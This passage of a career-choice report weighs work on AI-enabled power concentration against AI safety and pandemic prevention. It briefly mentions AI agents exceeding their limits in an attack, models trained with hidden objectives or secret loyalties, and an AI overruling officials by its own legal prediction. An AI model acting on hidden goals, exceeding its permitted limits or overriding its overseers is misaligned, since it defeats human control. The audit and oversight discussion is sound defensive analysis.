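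| Illustrative case | Value of joining the small field, compared with the large one |
|---|---|
| Equal losses and equal solvability | 30 times |
| The large field's problem has ten times the expected loss | 3 times |
| A doubling solves 10% of the large field's problem but 1% of the small field's | 3 times |
| Both of these differences | 0.3 times |
| Equal losses and solvability, but the small field has grown to 500 people | 3 times |

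Solvability is the hardest of the three to estimate, but it may vary less than people assume. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) starts from a typical problem, where doubling the resources solves 10%. If a problem were ten times harder, solving 10% of it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, and few solvable problems are that hard. If it were ten times easier, one doubling would solve it, and people rarely leave such an easy problem unsolved. Most problems should therefore fall within a factor of 100 of each other. That range is still wide enough to cancel a thirtyfold advantage, so the graduate can't choose just by comparing how many people work on each risk.

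### When a small field is a poor choice

Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess for someone who knows little about a problem, but sometimes people know more. One reader of the 2022 essay gave the example of COVID-19. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, yet raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have been almost useless, because nobody can vaccinate billions of people for $2 million. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a great deal. Returns to such a project rise at first, and a small early effort helps mainly by attracting a larger one.

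A field can also be empty because nobody knows how to begin, as with teleportation in physics, or because there is nobody to fund. Another reader considered adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors but rejected it because no organisation seemed to be working on it. Power concentration has a milder form of this problem. There are plenty of project ideas, but 80,000 Hours warns that few jobs exist, so someone who can start an organisation may be more useful than another applicant.

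New fields are often short of managers too. Suppose an experienced researcher achieves five times as much as a newcomer, and supervising the newcomer takes a fifth of her time. The newcomer then adds nothing overall until he can work alone.

A small field may also grow. The number of people in technical AI safety has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. If a field of 50 people grew at that rate, it would have about 340 after ten years, and one more person would then add about a seventh as much. This matters for a career that might last forty years, although people who join early can influence what those who join later do.

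### How many people work on each risk

When 80,000 Hours published its profile of AI-enabled power concentration in 2025, it knew of a few dozen people working to reduce the risk, and even fewer doing so full time. In 2026, a researcher in the field guessed that perhaps a dozen people worked on it full time. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately.

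That round was probably the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which offered up to $4 million and funded 13 projects. One team is building a model to forecast different kinds of lock-in, and journalists at CalMatters and The Markup are tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. Some of these projects deal with fairly ordinary corporate influence, so even the $4 million probably overstates the spending on extreme power concentration.

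More money is coming from Longview Philanthropy, whose *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* took applications until 2 July 2026. Longview expected typical grants to be $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, so a single large grant could provide half as much in one year as the whole earlier programme. It also offered to support individuals, usually for about three months, while they moved into the field. The request gives no total budget, but a handful of large grants could easily double the number of people working in the field.

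The AI safety field is much bigger. Its organisations had about 1,100 full-time workers, according to a 2025 tally, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The count is rough, as a member of one research centre said it had about 18 such workers, not 10, and someone at another thought that perhaps only a quarter of its 25 listed staff should be counted. Philanthropists gave the field $110–130 million in 2024, according to *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page.

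If 50 people work on power concentration, about 22 times as many work on AI safety. That ratio is within MacAskill's guess that AI safety gets 10 to 100 times as much quality-adjusted money and labour from longtermists and the AI safety community.

For biosecurity, the result depends on which spending is counted. The US government spent about $23 billion on it in 2023, according to an estimate that a reader cited in response to *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*. That is almost 6,000 times the $4 million round, but governments spend much of this money preparing for outbreaks that would never threaten human survival. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has granted more than $260 million through its programme on global biological catastrophes, according to Longterm Wiki. That is about 65 times the round. The second comparison is fairer, though it sets many years of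 grants against a single round.

The way people define a field can also make it look neglected. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones. "AI-enabled extreme power concentration" is narrow, while "AI safety" covers dozens of research topics. One of them is AI control, which aims to prevent misaligned systems from doing harm even if nobody can fix their goals. In the 2025 tally, the organisations that specialised in AI control had 11 people in total. Someone who compared power concentration with AI control alone could conclude that power concentration was the more crowded field.

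Judges, election officials and investigative journalists also protect against tyranny without thinking about AI. 80,000 Hours usually counts such indirect effort under solvability rather than neglectedness, because people working directly on the problem will find that others have already tried some of the best ideas. AI safety researchers who look for hidden goals in AI models also help prevent coups, so the true gap is probably smaller than 22 to 1.

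Some insiders already think the next talented person should work on power concentration. At the Existential Security Summit in February 2026, MacAskill asked participants to rank nine areas by where they would assign a highly capable person who would be productive in any of them. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risk fifth. But only 16 people responded, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond were probably not typical. They had also presumably read many of the same essays, so their agreement is weak evidence that power concentration is the best area for another person to work on.

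Errors in estimating the scale of a risk can easily be as large as the gaps in staffing. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports estimates from above 1 in 10,000 to as high as 1 in 100 for the chance that a biological catastrophe causes extinction within a century. Switching from one end of that range to the other would change the graduate's estimate of the value of joining the pandemic group by a factor of 100.

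### What people can do about each risk

The evidence for countermeasures is strongest for pandemics. Vaccines, masks and disease monitoring have long track records against natural diseases. Nobody has tested them against a virus designed to kill everyone, but a good mask filters the air whether the virus is natural or engineered. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a recruiting post from July 2026, claims that experts largely agree on how to reduce the risk and that the main shortage is people. A recruiter has reason to be optimistic, but Lewis, in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, also saw many ways to reduce the risk a little at a time, though he didn't expect easy "silver bullets".

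The evidence is mixed on how much one more person's work would reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Researchers can test today's models and see what fails, which is a great advantage over guessing what future dictators would do. But the Hugging Face attack showed that current methods don't reliably keep AI agents within their limits, and methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

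So few people have tried to prevent AI-enabled power concentration that nobody knows yet what works, according to 80,000 Hours. One of the more developed ideas is law-following AI. If a president ordered an automated army to cancel an election, its AI systems would refuse, as human soldiers might have.

Orders that are only arguably illegal are the hard case. Longview Philanthropy asks what an AI should do with an order that looks valid but that the AI expects a court to strike down later. If the AI obeys, someone plotting to seize power needs only a plausible legal excuse, but if it refuses, its engineers have let a machine overrule elected officials based on its own prediction. A ruler who controls the legislature could also change the law.

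Other proposals spread control more widely. Governments could design chains of command so that no one person controls all their autonomous weapons. They could keep the logs of their AI systems as official records, so that courts and legislators can find out what officials asked for. AI companies could give Congress and outside auditors access to models too dangerous to release. Developers could build more data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that no single government can switch off everyone else's AI.

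There is some reason to expect these ideas to help, because they resemble checks that already restrain leaders, such as divided command and public records. But 80,000 Hours points out that people in authority may be able to remove such safeguards once they become inconvenient. A rule that an executive can suspend by decree will do little to restrain that executive, so measures that many separate organisations would have to dismantle look more promising.

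On present evidence, doubling the effort would reduce the risk from pandemics more reliably than the risk from power concentration. But the estimate for power concentration is much less certain, and people could improve it by trying different approaches. If the first fifty people found one that worked well, hundreds of others could follow them. Another year of familiar work in a large field would teach people less.

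### Measures that help with both

The graduate may not have to choose between the two risks if she works on AI. In an alignment audit, people examine a model for goals that its developer hasn't disclosed. They may find an accidental goal that could lead to an AI takeover, or a secret loyalty that an executive put there. Researchers have already shown that models can be trained to have hidden objectives, but so far these are basic and easy to detect. Later ones could be much harder to find, especially if the company refuses auditors full access or if its AI is far better than their tools.

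An audit is also useless if someone changes the model afterwards. Longview suggests hashing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. If an independent registry kept the hash of the version that passed the audit, an army could check that it had received the same version.

Information security helps for similar reasons. It makes a dangerous model harder for terrorists to steal and for insiders to tamper with. It also slows the spread of AI to competitors, which concentrates power a little, but 80,000 Hours expects better security to reduce concentration overall.

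Whistleblower protection helps employees who discover that their company has skipped a safety test, or who discover a plot to seize power. It will become less useful as AI replaces employees, because fewer people will be there to notice wrongdoing. Longview would therefore like to fund ways for government AI systems to report illegal requests. Transparency rules can also reveal both kinds of danger, for example by making companies disclose what their best models can do and who is using them.

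Suppose the expected losses from extinction and power concentration are each 0.5% of the future's value. A project that removed a millionth of both losses would be worth twice as much as one that removed a millionth of only one. Audits and model testing could reduce both risks, but many people in AI safety already work on them, so someone who joins them loses some of the advantage of working in a small field. Audits and model testing would also do little about a pandemic that someone created without AI.

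### Measures that trade one risk for the other

The two aims conflict most clearly over centralising AI development. A single project would have no competitors, so it could spend more time on safety, and fewer people would have access to AI that can help design biological weapons. But whoever ran the project could gain control of everything that depended on its AI. The Strong World Government case poses the same dilemma.

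The case for centralising is weaker if the attempt itself is dangerous. 80,000 Hours argues that competing to run the only project could make rivals take more risks, because the loser would get nothing. Regulation, international agreements and better alignment methods might reduce extinction risk without putting one group in charge. Someone who expects all of these to fail has a better argument for a single project, but should still want several independent bodies to control it.

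If everyone can use the best AI models, no company or government has an exclusive advantage, but no one prevents a terrorist from using them either. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing capabilities widely when that is safe, and only with trusted bodies such as Congress when it isn't. One of the Future of Life Institute's grants supports research on safeguards that users cannot remove from open-weight models, which would make it safer to give such models to everyone. If that research fails, people who want to spread power will have to accept more risk of misuse.

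More data centres in other democracies would make the United States less dominant, but they might also speed up AI development and leave less time to make it safe.

One reader criticised the 80,000 Hours profile for leaving out another option, a ban on superintelligence until people know how to use it well. The reader called this a stopgap. The ban would reduce the risk of AI takeover and deprive would-be dictators of the most powerful tool they could have. It would also give researchers time to develop better audits and legislators time to pass laws.

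A ban could fail in two ways. Less capable AI might still be good enough to replace soldiers and officials, so a coup could happen without anyone breaking the rules. Or one government might secretly break them and gain exclusive control of more capable AI, leaving its rivals with nothing comparable to resist it with. Enforcing the ban would require inspecting large data centres, probably in several countries, and overseeing the inspectors. If governments could verify compliance, a ban would still be one of the few measures that would greatly reduce both AI risks.

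### How work on power concentration can backfire

A detailed account of how to seize power is useful both to people who want to prevent it and to those who want to do it. Presidents already know that a loyal army would help them. The technical details of making an AI model secretly loyal to someone are less obvious, so publishing them could do more harm. Biosecurity researchers face the same problem when they describe which viruses would be most dangerous.

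Warnings about power concentration can also start a race for power. If the head of one AI company becomes convinced that rivals are planning to take over, he may try to do it first, even if he had no such ambition before. Publicity could also alert people who stand to gain from concentrated power, and they could organise against safeguards that might otherwise have passed quietly.

Some safeguards move power instead of dispersing it. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a company seizes control and a 4% chance that a government does. Strict government oversight might reduce the company's chance to 1% but raise the government's to 5%. The total would fall from 7% to 6%, half the drop in the company's chance. If the government's chance rose to 7% instead, the total would increase to 8%. The state could even use Longview's registry of model weights to control how companies train their models.

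To allow for the chance that her work backfires, the graduate should subtract the expected harm from the expected benefit. We assumed at the beginning of this report that her work on tyranny would lower its chance by two in a million, which was worth 0.00012 points, compared with 0.0001 for her work on pandemics. Suppose instead that the work on tyranny has a 90% chance of lowering the risk by two in a million and a 10% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 in a million, worth 0.000096 points, which is slightly less than the work on pandemics.

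A 30% chance of doing as much harm as the hoped-for good would reduce the work's expected benefit by 60%. If the possible harm were three times as large as the possible benefit, a 25% chance of it would cancel the benefit. If neglectedness made the work thirty times as valuable as risk-free work in the crowded field, a 40% chance of equal harm would leave a fifth of that value, so the work would still be six times as good. But if harm is as likely as benefit and equally large, the expected value is zero, however few people work on the problem.

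Luke Muehlhauser, who has worked on AI governance as a grantmaker, reportedly said that almost all the AI interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. This may be too pessimistic about audits and whistleblower protection, which are hard for someone plotting to seize power to exploit. It is more plausible for publicity campaigns and new government powers.

80,000 Hours therefore advises most people to keep power concentration in mind in their present work instead of working on it directly. It advises those who do work on it directly to favor safeguards over detailed descriptions of how a plot might succeed, and to use less hostile language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". Longview asks applicants to explain how others could misuse their results and refuses to fund partisan projects or attempts to influence elections.

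## How to choose a job in the light of this

So far, this report has valued one more person's work by assuming that she is an average newcomer. Someone choosing a job should multiply that value by her personal fit, which 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* expresses as a ratio. A fit of 2 means she would be twice as productive in the long term as the average of the other people likely to take the job.

### A microbiologist and a lawyer

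Suppose that an average newcomer does 1 unit of good a year in biosecurity and 3 in power concentration. A microbiologist would be five times as effective as the average in biosecurity but only average in power concentration, so she would do 5 units of good in the first field and 3 in the second. A constitutional lawyer would be average in both, because she could draft rules for laboratories as well as she could draft limits on a president's use of AI, so she would do three times as much good in power concentration.

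| | Good done per year in biosecurity | Good done per year in power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Microbiologist | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Constitutional lawyer | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

The microbiologist should stay where she is, and the lawyer should move. The microbiologist would have a reason to move only if work on power concentration were worth more than five times as much at the margin as work on biosecurity. Only the ratio between her two fits matters, so she doesn't have to be exceptional to have this advantage. If she were twice as good as average in biosecurity and 40% as good as average in power concentration, the ratio would still be five.

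### How much people differ

A fivefold advantage is plausible only in some jobs. According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), the top 10% of workers in many ordinary jobs produce about a quarter of the output, or 2.5 times the average. The differences are larger in fields such as research. In one study of expert performance, the top 10% made about half of all contributions and the bottom half made only 15%, so someone in the top tenth produced, on average, five times the overall average and about 17 times as much as someone in the bottom half. Start-ups are even more unequal, with about 1% of founders holding 80% of the equity in a sample from the investor Y Combinator.

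Some of this inequality comes from luck. A lottery has a few huge winners, even though every ticket has the same chance. Popularity also exaggerates small differences. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people* discussed authors who stay on the bestseller list 25 times longer than the median author there, and guessed that they and their marketing teams were only a little more talented. Scientists likewise tend to cite papers that others already cite.

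Small differences in ability can produce large differences in results even without luck. Suppose a project succeeds only if someone gets ten steps right. A person who gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about 35% of the time, and one who gets each right 95% of the time will succeed about 60%. In science at least, part of the difference is predictable, since high-school scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks a researcher could multiply her expected output several times over by moving from a field where she would be at the 80th percentile to one where she would be at the 90th or 95th.

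### How well anyone can predict fit

Employers have tried for a century to predict who will do well, with modest success. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports how strongly common selection methods correlate with job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Structured interviews, which put the same planned questions to every candidate, have a correlation of 0.42. The figure is 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for samples of the work, 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.07 for years of experience. Most of these figures are lower than earlier estimates, because past researchers overcorrected for employers seeing only a narrow range of people.

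Even the best of these methods explains only about 18% of the variation in performance (0.42 squared). A candidate whose interview is two standard deviations above average should expect to perform about 0.8 standard deviations above average. Combining methods helps, but not enormously. Interests are also a weak guide, though perhaps a better one than 80,000 Hours suggests when it says that interest-based career tests barely predict performance. Sackett and colleagues put the correlation at 0.24, up from an older estimate of 0.10, but it varies widely and is close to zero in some settings.

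The microbiologist should therefore doubt her fivefold advantage. If it is really twofold, the threefold advantage of work on power concentration is larger, and she should move. But the threefold figure is also a guess, and if it is really 1.5, she should stay even if her own advantage is only twofold. She should discount both numbers, and the threefold one probably more, because a rough count of how many people work on each problem is probably weaker evidence than ten years of good results in a laboratory.

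The graduate has no such record, so her estimates of fit should stay close to average until she has tested them.

### Who is well placed

80,000 Hours advises most people not to work on power concentration directly, but thinks this work is "pretty likely" to be the best option for someone well placed to do it. Everyone else can still bear the risk in mind. For example, an official who drafts rules for AI companies could check that a new licensing power wouldn't let one minister decide who gets the best models.

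How well placed someone is depends partly on their skills. Lawyers can work out what AI systems should do with illegal orders, machine-learning engineers can audit models for hidden goals, and security specialists can stop insiders from tampering with them. Software developers can build tools that help voters and journalists understand what is happening. Hadshar, who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem, told the charity that she would choose this last area if she had to pick one, because better public understanding makes both coups and economic domination harder. She also suspects that many coups would come at the end of a long, messy process, by which time plans to protect today's government might be useless.

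Judging whether your work could backfire matters as much as skill. Hadshar first wrote her profile about AI-enabled coups, then widened it to power concentration, partly because the first title was more likely to start a political fight. She also considers what a particular reader already knows. Because she has no technical training, she thinks she is unlikely to give the head of an AI company a new idea, but she might give one to the ruler of a country with little AI. She warns that the work doesn't suit researchers who need to publish whatever they think is true.

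80,000 Hours tells people to work on something else if they lack this judgement and have nobody with good judgement to give them feedback. The second condition is more useful, because people with poor judgement rarely know it. A researcher is safer if she can name two experienced colleagues who would tell her when not to publish a paper, and would take their advice, than if she relies on her own judgement alone.

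### Jobs and training places in 2026

Few employers specialise in the problem. Forethought has a standing call for people interested in extreme power concentration. It shares the responses with other researchers in the field and can sometimes help with money or mentoring, though 80,000 Hours warns that not everyone will get a reply. Forethought had 15 staff when it advertised for a second member of its operations team, with applications due in August 2026 (*Operations Associate / Manager*). Some of them do jobs other than research, such as persuading AI companies to adopt safeguards (*A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*).

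Some of this work is open to newcomers. In 2025, Forethought advertised for a *(Senior) Research Fellow* with either a strong research record or a commitment to learning fast. Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Institute for Law & AI have also worked on the problem or shown interest in it. Longview Philanthropy's funding for individuals covered post-doctoral posts, independent study and time away from teaching.

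Short fellowships are easier to find. The lawyer might suit Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026), a funded three-month programme in San Francisco where economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations study questions such as how AI will distribute power. MATS's *Forethought* describes a mentoring stream for researchers that covers power concentration and broader questions about the arrival of advanced AI. For people who want to work in government, IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers $18,000 or $24,000 for three months, depending on seniority. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* was open to beginners and to professionals from neighbouring fields.

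Most of these programmes teach AI policy or AI safety in general. A fellow can therefore put off choosing between AI takeover and human power grabs until she knows more about both, but she would learn little about preventing pandemics.

### Choosing as part of a community

The best job for one person can depend on what others do. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* imagines two people, Carlie and Dave, who can each do research or outreach. Carlie would have 2 units of impact in research and 7 in outreach, while Dave would have 1 and 4. If there is room for both in outreach, both should do it. But if each role needs only one person, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8 rather than the 6 they would have if they swapped. Research is then Dave's comparative advantage, even though Carlie is better at it and he is better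 at outreach.

This works only if Carlie and Dave respond to each other's choices. If Dave will do outreach whatever she does, Carlie should do research, where she adds 2 units instead of duplicating his work. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* argues that cases like theirs are rare and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps. 80,000 Hours recommends starting with the job where one would do the most good regardless of other people's choices, then adjusting that choice if there is good evidence about what they will do.

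The main danger for the lawyer is that too many people follow the same reasoning. With logarithmic returns, the threefold advantage of work on power concentration would disappear if the field grew from 50 people to 150. If a hundred lawyers moved into it at once without telling each other, the last of them would be no more useful than before.

The graduate's choice also affects what the runner-up does. Suppose she would achieve 10 units in the pandemic group and 8 in the power group. If she turns down the pandemic job, another applicant will take it and achieve 9, but if she accepts it, that applicant will do something else worth 6. Nobody else is suitable for the power job. The total is therefore 16 (10 + 6) if she takes the pandemic job and 17 (8 + 9) if she takes the power job, so the power job is slightly better, although she would achieve less in it herself.

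She can ask both employers how good the next candidate is and what that person would otherwise do. 80,000 Hours also suggests asking how large a donation the organisation would accept in place of the applicant. The answers will be rough, and an employer may flatter someone it wants to hire, but asking is still better than assuming the job would stay empty without her.

### Training, switching and short timelines

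Many people expect AGI soon enough to affect whether long training is worthwhile. Among the 59 people surveyed for the February 2026 meeting on existential risk, the median respondent saw an even chance of AGI by 2033. In a much larger survey of AI researchers, which 80,000 Hours cites, the date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Suppose the graduate can start work now and do 1 unit of good a year, or spend five years on a doctorate and then do 3 units a year. If her work stops mattering when AGI arrives, the results are:

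| Years until AGI | Start now | Five-year doctorate first | One-year course that doubles her output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| 21 | 21 | 48 | 40 |

The doctorate is better than starting now only if AGI is more than seven and a half years away. But it is only slightly worse if AGI takes seven years and much better if it takes 21, so it is the better choice for someone who thinks those two equally likely. The short course does well in every row of the table. Early work may also deserve extra weight because, as Hadshar points out, AI could help people with problems that arise late, but only people can prepare for those that arise first.

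The same reasoning applies to changing fields. An experienced biologist who retrains loses years of good work as well as the value of her expertise, and *Comparative advantage in the talent market* notes that major switches make more sense early in a career. Some of her skills may transfer. If she has learned which experiments not to publish, she has practice in withholding information that few people working on power concentration have. Managers, fundraisers and security engineers lose less by switching, because both fields need them.

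For people unsure which risk is greater, a job that builds skills useful against both is often a good first step. A security engineer at an AI company helps to prevent both AI takeover and human power grabs, and could later move to a biosecurity group. But she may never learn enough about either problem to do the work that only specialists can do, so this approach makes more sense for two or three years than for twenty.

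### A cheap test of fit

80,000 Hours recommends a series of tests, starting with the quickest. The first is one or two hours of reading, followed by a two-hour conversation with someone in the field. The next step is to spend about 20 hours on three more conversations and a book or two, and then one to four weeks on a project. It recommends committing to an internship or degree of two months to two years only after these steps.

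The graduate could spend two weeks on each problem. For power concentration, she might write a memo on how an army's AI should respond to an order that looks lawful but probably isn't. For pandemics, she might work out how many masks a city would need to keep its water and electricity running. She could then ask people who have hired for each kind of job to compare her memos with those of other applicants. Work samples predict performance imperfectly, as the figure of 0.33 shows, so she shouldn't rule out a problem because of one bad memo. She would also find out which subject she kept thinking about afterwards.

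These tests take four weeks, or about 0.2% of a forty-year career, so they make up for the lost time if they have a 1% chance of leading her to a job where she does 20% more good. Someone who wants a longer trial could take a fellowship. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) advertised nine weeks in London, with up to six more months for strong projects. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* (Reuben, 2026) describes a ten-week programme that starts in January, though applications closed in September.

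### When everyone else is switching

A newcomer can't investigate everything, so she has to trust other people about some of it, which is risky when those people trust each other. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, lists several things that might have led longtermists to switch to power concentration without being good reasons to switch. The upheaval on OpenAI's board made the ambitions of AI leaders vivid, even if those ambitions were no greater than one should have expected. Growing division in the United States made protecting democracy feel more urgent. Many possible allies who don't think about the far future find power concentration more plausible than extinction, which gives longtermists an incentive to emphasise it. Hutchinson worries that she is partly following the mood around her.

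At the February meeting, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing humans from using AI to take over. A critic objected that the organisers had invited many people who already shared this outlook, circulated memos that promoted it, and presented the guests' agreement as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that the guests had chosen the prominent memos by vote, and that many had probably answered before reading them.

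Agreement is strong evidence only if people reached it independently. Suppose one well-informed person switching to power concentration should double the odds that it is the better cause. Five people who each switched independently should multiply the odds by 32, but if four of them copied the first, the odds should only double. The graduate can ask people who have switched what persuaded them, and count those who name the same essay as one person.

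She can also ask which input to the comparison each reason changes. OpenAI's troubles should raise her estimate of the probability of a power grab only if she previously thought better of AI leaders. Political division might also raise that estimate, unless she had already accounted for it. The cause's wide appeal is a fair reason to think the problem is more solvable, because passing laws takes votes, but it doesn't make a power grab more likely or more harmful. A reason that changes none of the inputs is probably social.

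People who dismiss the new view as fashionable have as much reason to question how they came to focus on extinction. Hutchinson suspects that she relied too much on a strong intuition that nothing but extinction could have lasting effects. That intuition may be a poor guide to a world with superintelligent AI.

Writing down in advance what would change her mind helps the graduate avoid being swept along later. These are some possible events:

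| Event | What it should change | Which work it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors find a secret loyalty in an AI system that an army already uses | Probability of power concentration | Power concentration |
| Experiments show that AI systems keep the same goals through years of learning | Chance that a regime is permanent | Power concentration |
| An amateur uses AI to make a dangerous new virus | Probability of extinction | Pandemics |
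| The number of people working on power concentration grows from 50 to 500 | Neglectedness | Pandemics |
| Two years in a job bring poor results and discouraging feedback | Personal fit | The other job |
| A famous longtermist changes fields | Nothing, unless she gives a new reason | Neither |

She should review the list perhaps once a year. Switching fields takes time, and someone who switched after each alarming headline would not stay in any field long enough to become good at it.

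### Should anyone choose a career like this?

Many people think it is wrong to choose a life's work by multiplying guesses. In a 1973 example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job and probably make faster progress. If only consequences matter, it seems George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning treated George's deepest convictions, which make his life his own, as just one more thing to weigh.

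A sensible calculation already gives people's feelings a good deal of weight. 80,000 Hours says it would almost never encourage someone to pursue a career they disliked, because success takes years and unhappy people rarely stay that long. If the microbiologist did 3 units of good a year working on power concentration but quit after four years, she would achieve 12 units. If she spent twenty years in work she loved, she would achieve 20 units even at 1 unit a year.

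This doesn't fully answer Williams, because it treats George's convictions only as a sign of how long he will last in the job. A better reply is that the arithmetic can help someone choose between jobs she could take with a clear conscience, and that she may refuse the others even if the arithmetic favors them. The graduate has no objection to either of her offers, so she can ask where she would do more good.

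People disagree about how early to ask that question. *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* recommends first finding jobs that do a lot of good and only then asking which would suit you. One reader replied that this is extremely hard for someone who has devoted her adult life to one cause, and would start by helping her do more good within it. The first approach suits the graduate, who hasn't committed to anything yet, while the second may suit the microbiologist, who could use her knowledge of biology to ask who would control a government's emergency powers in the next pandemic.
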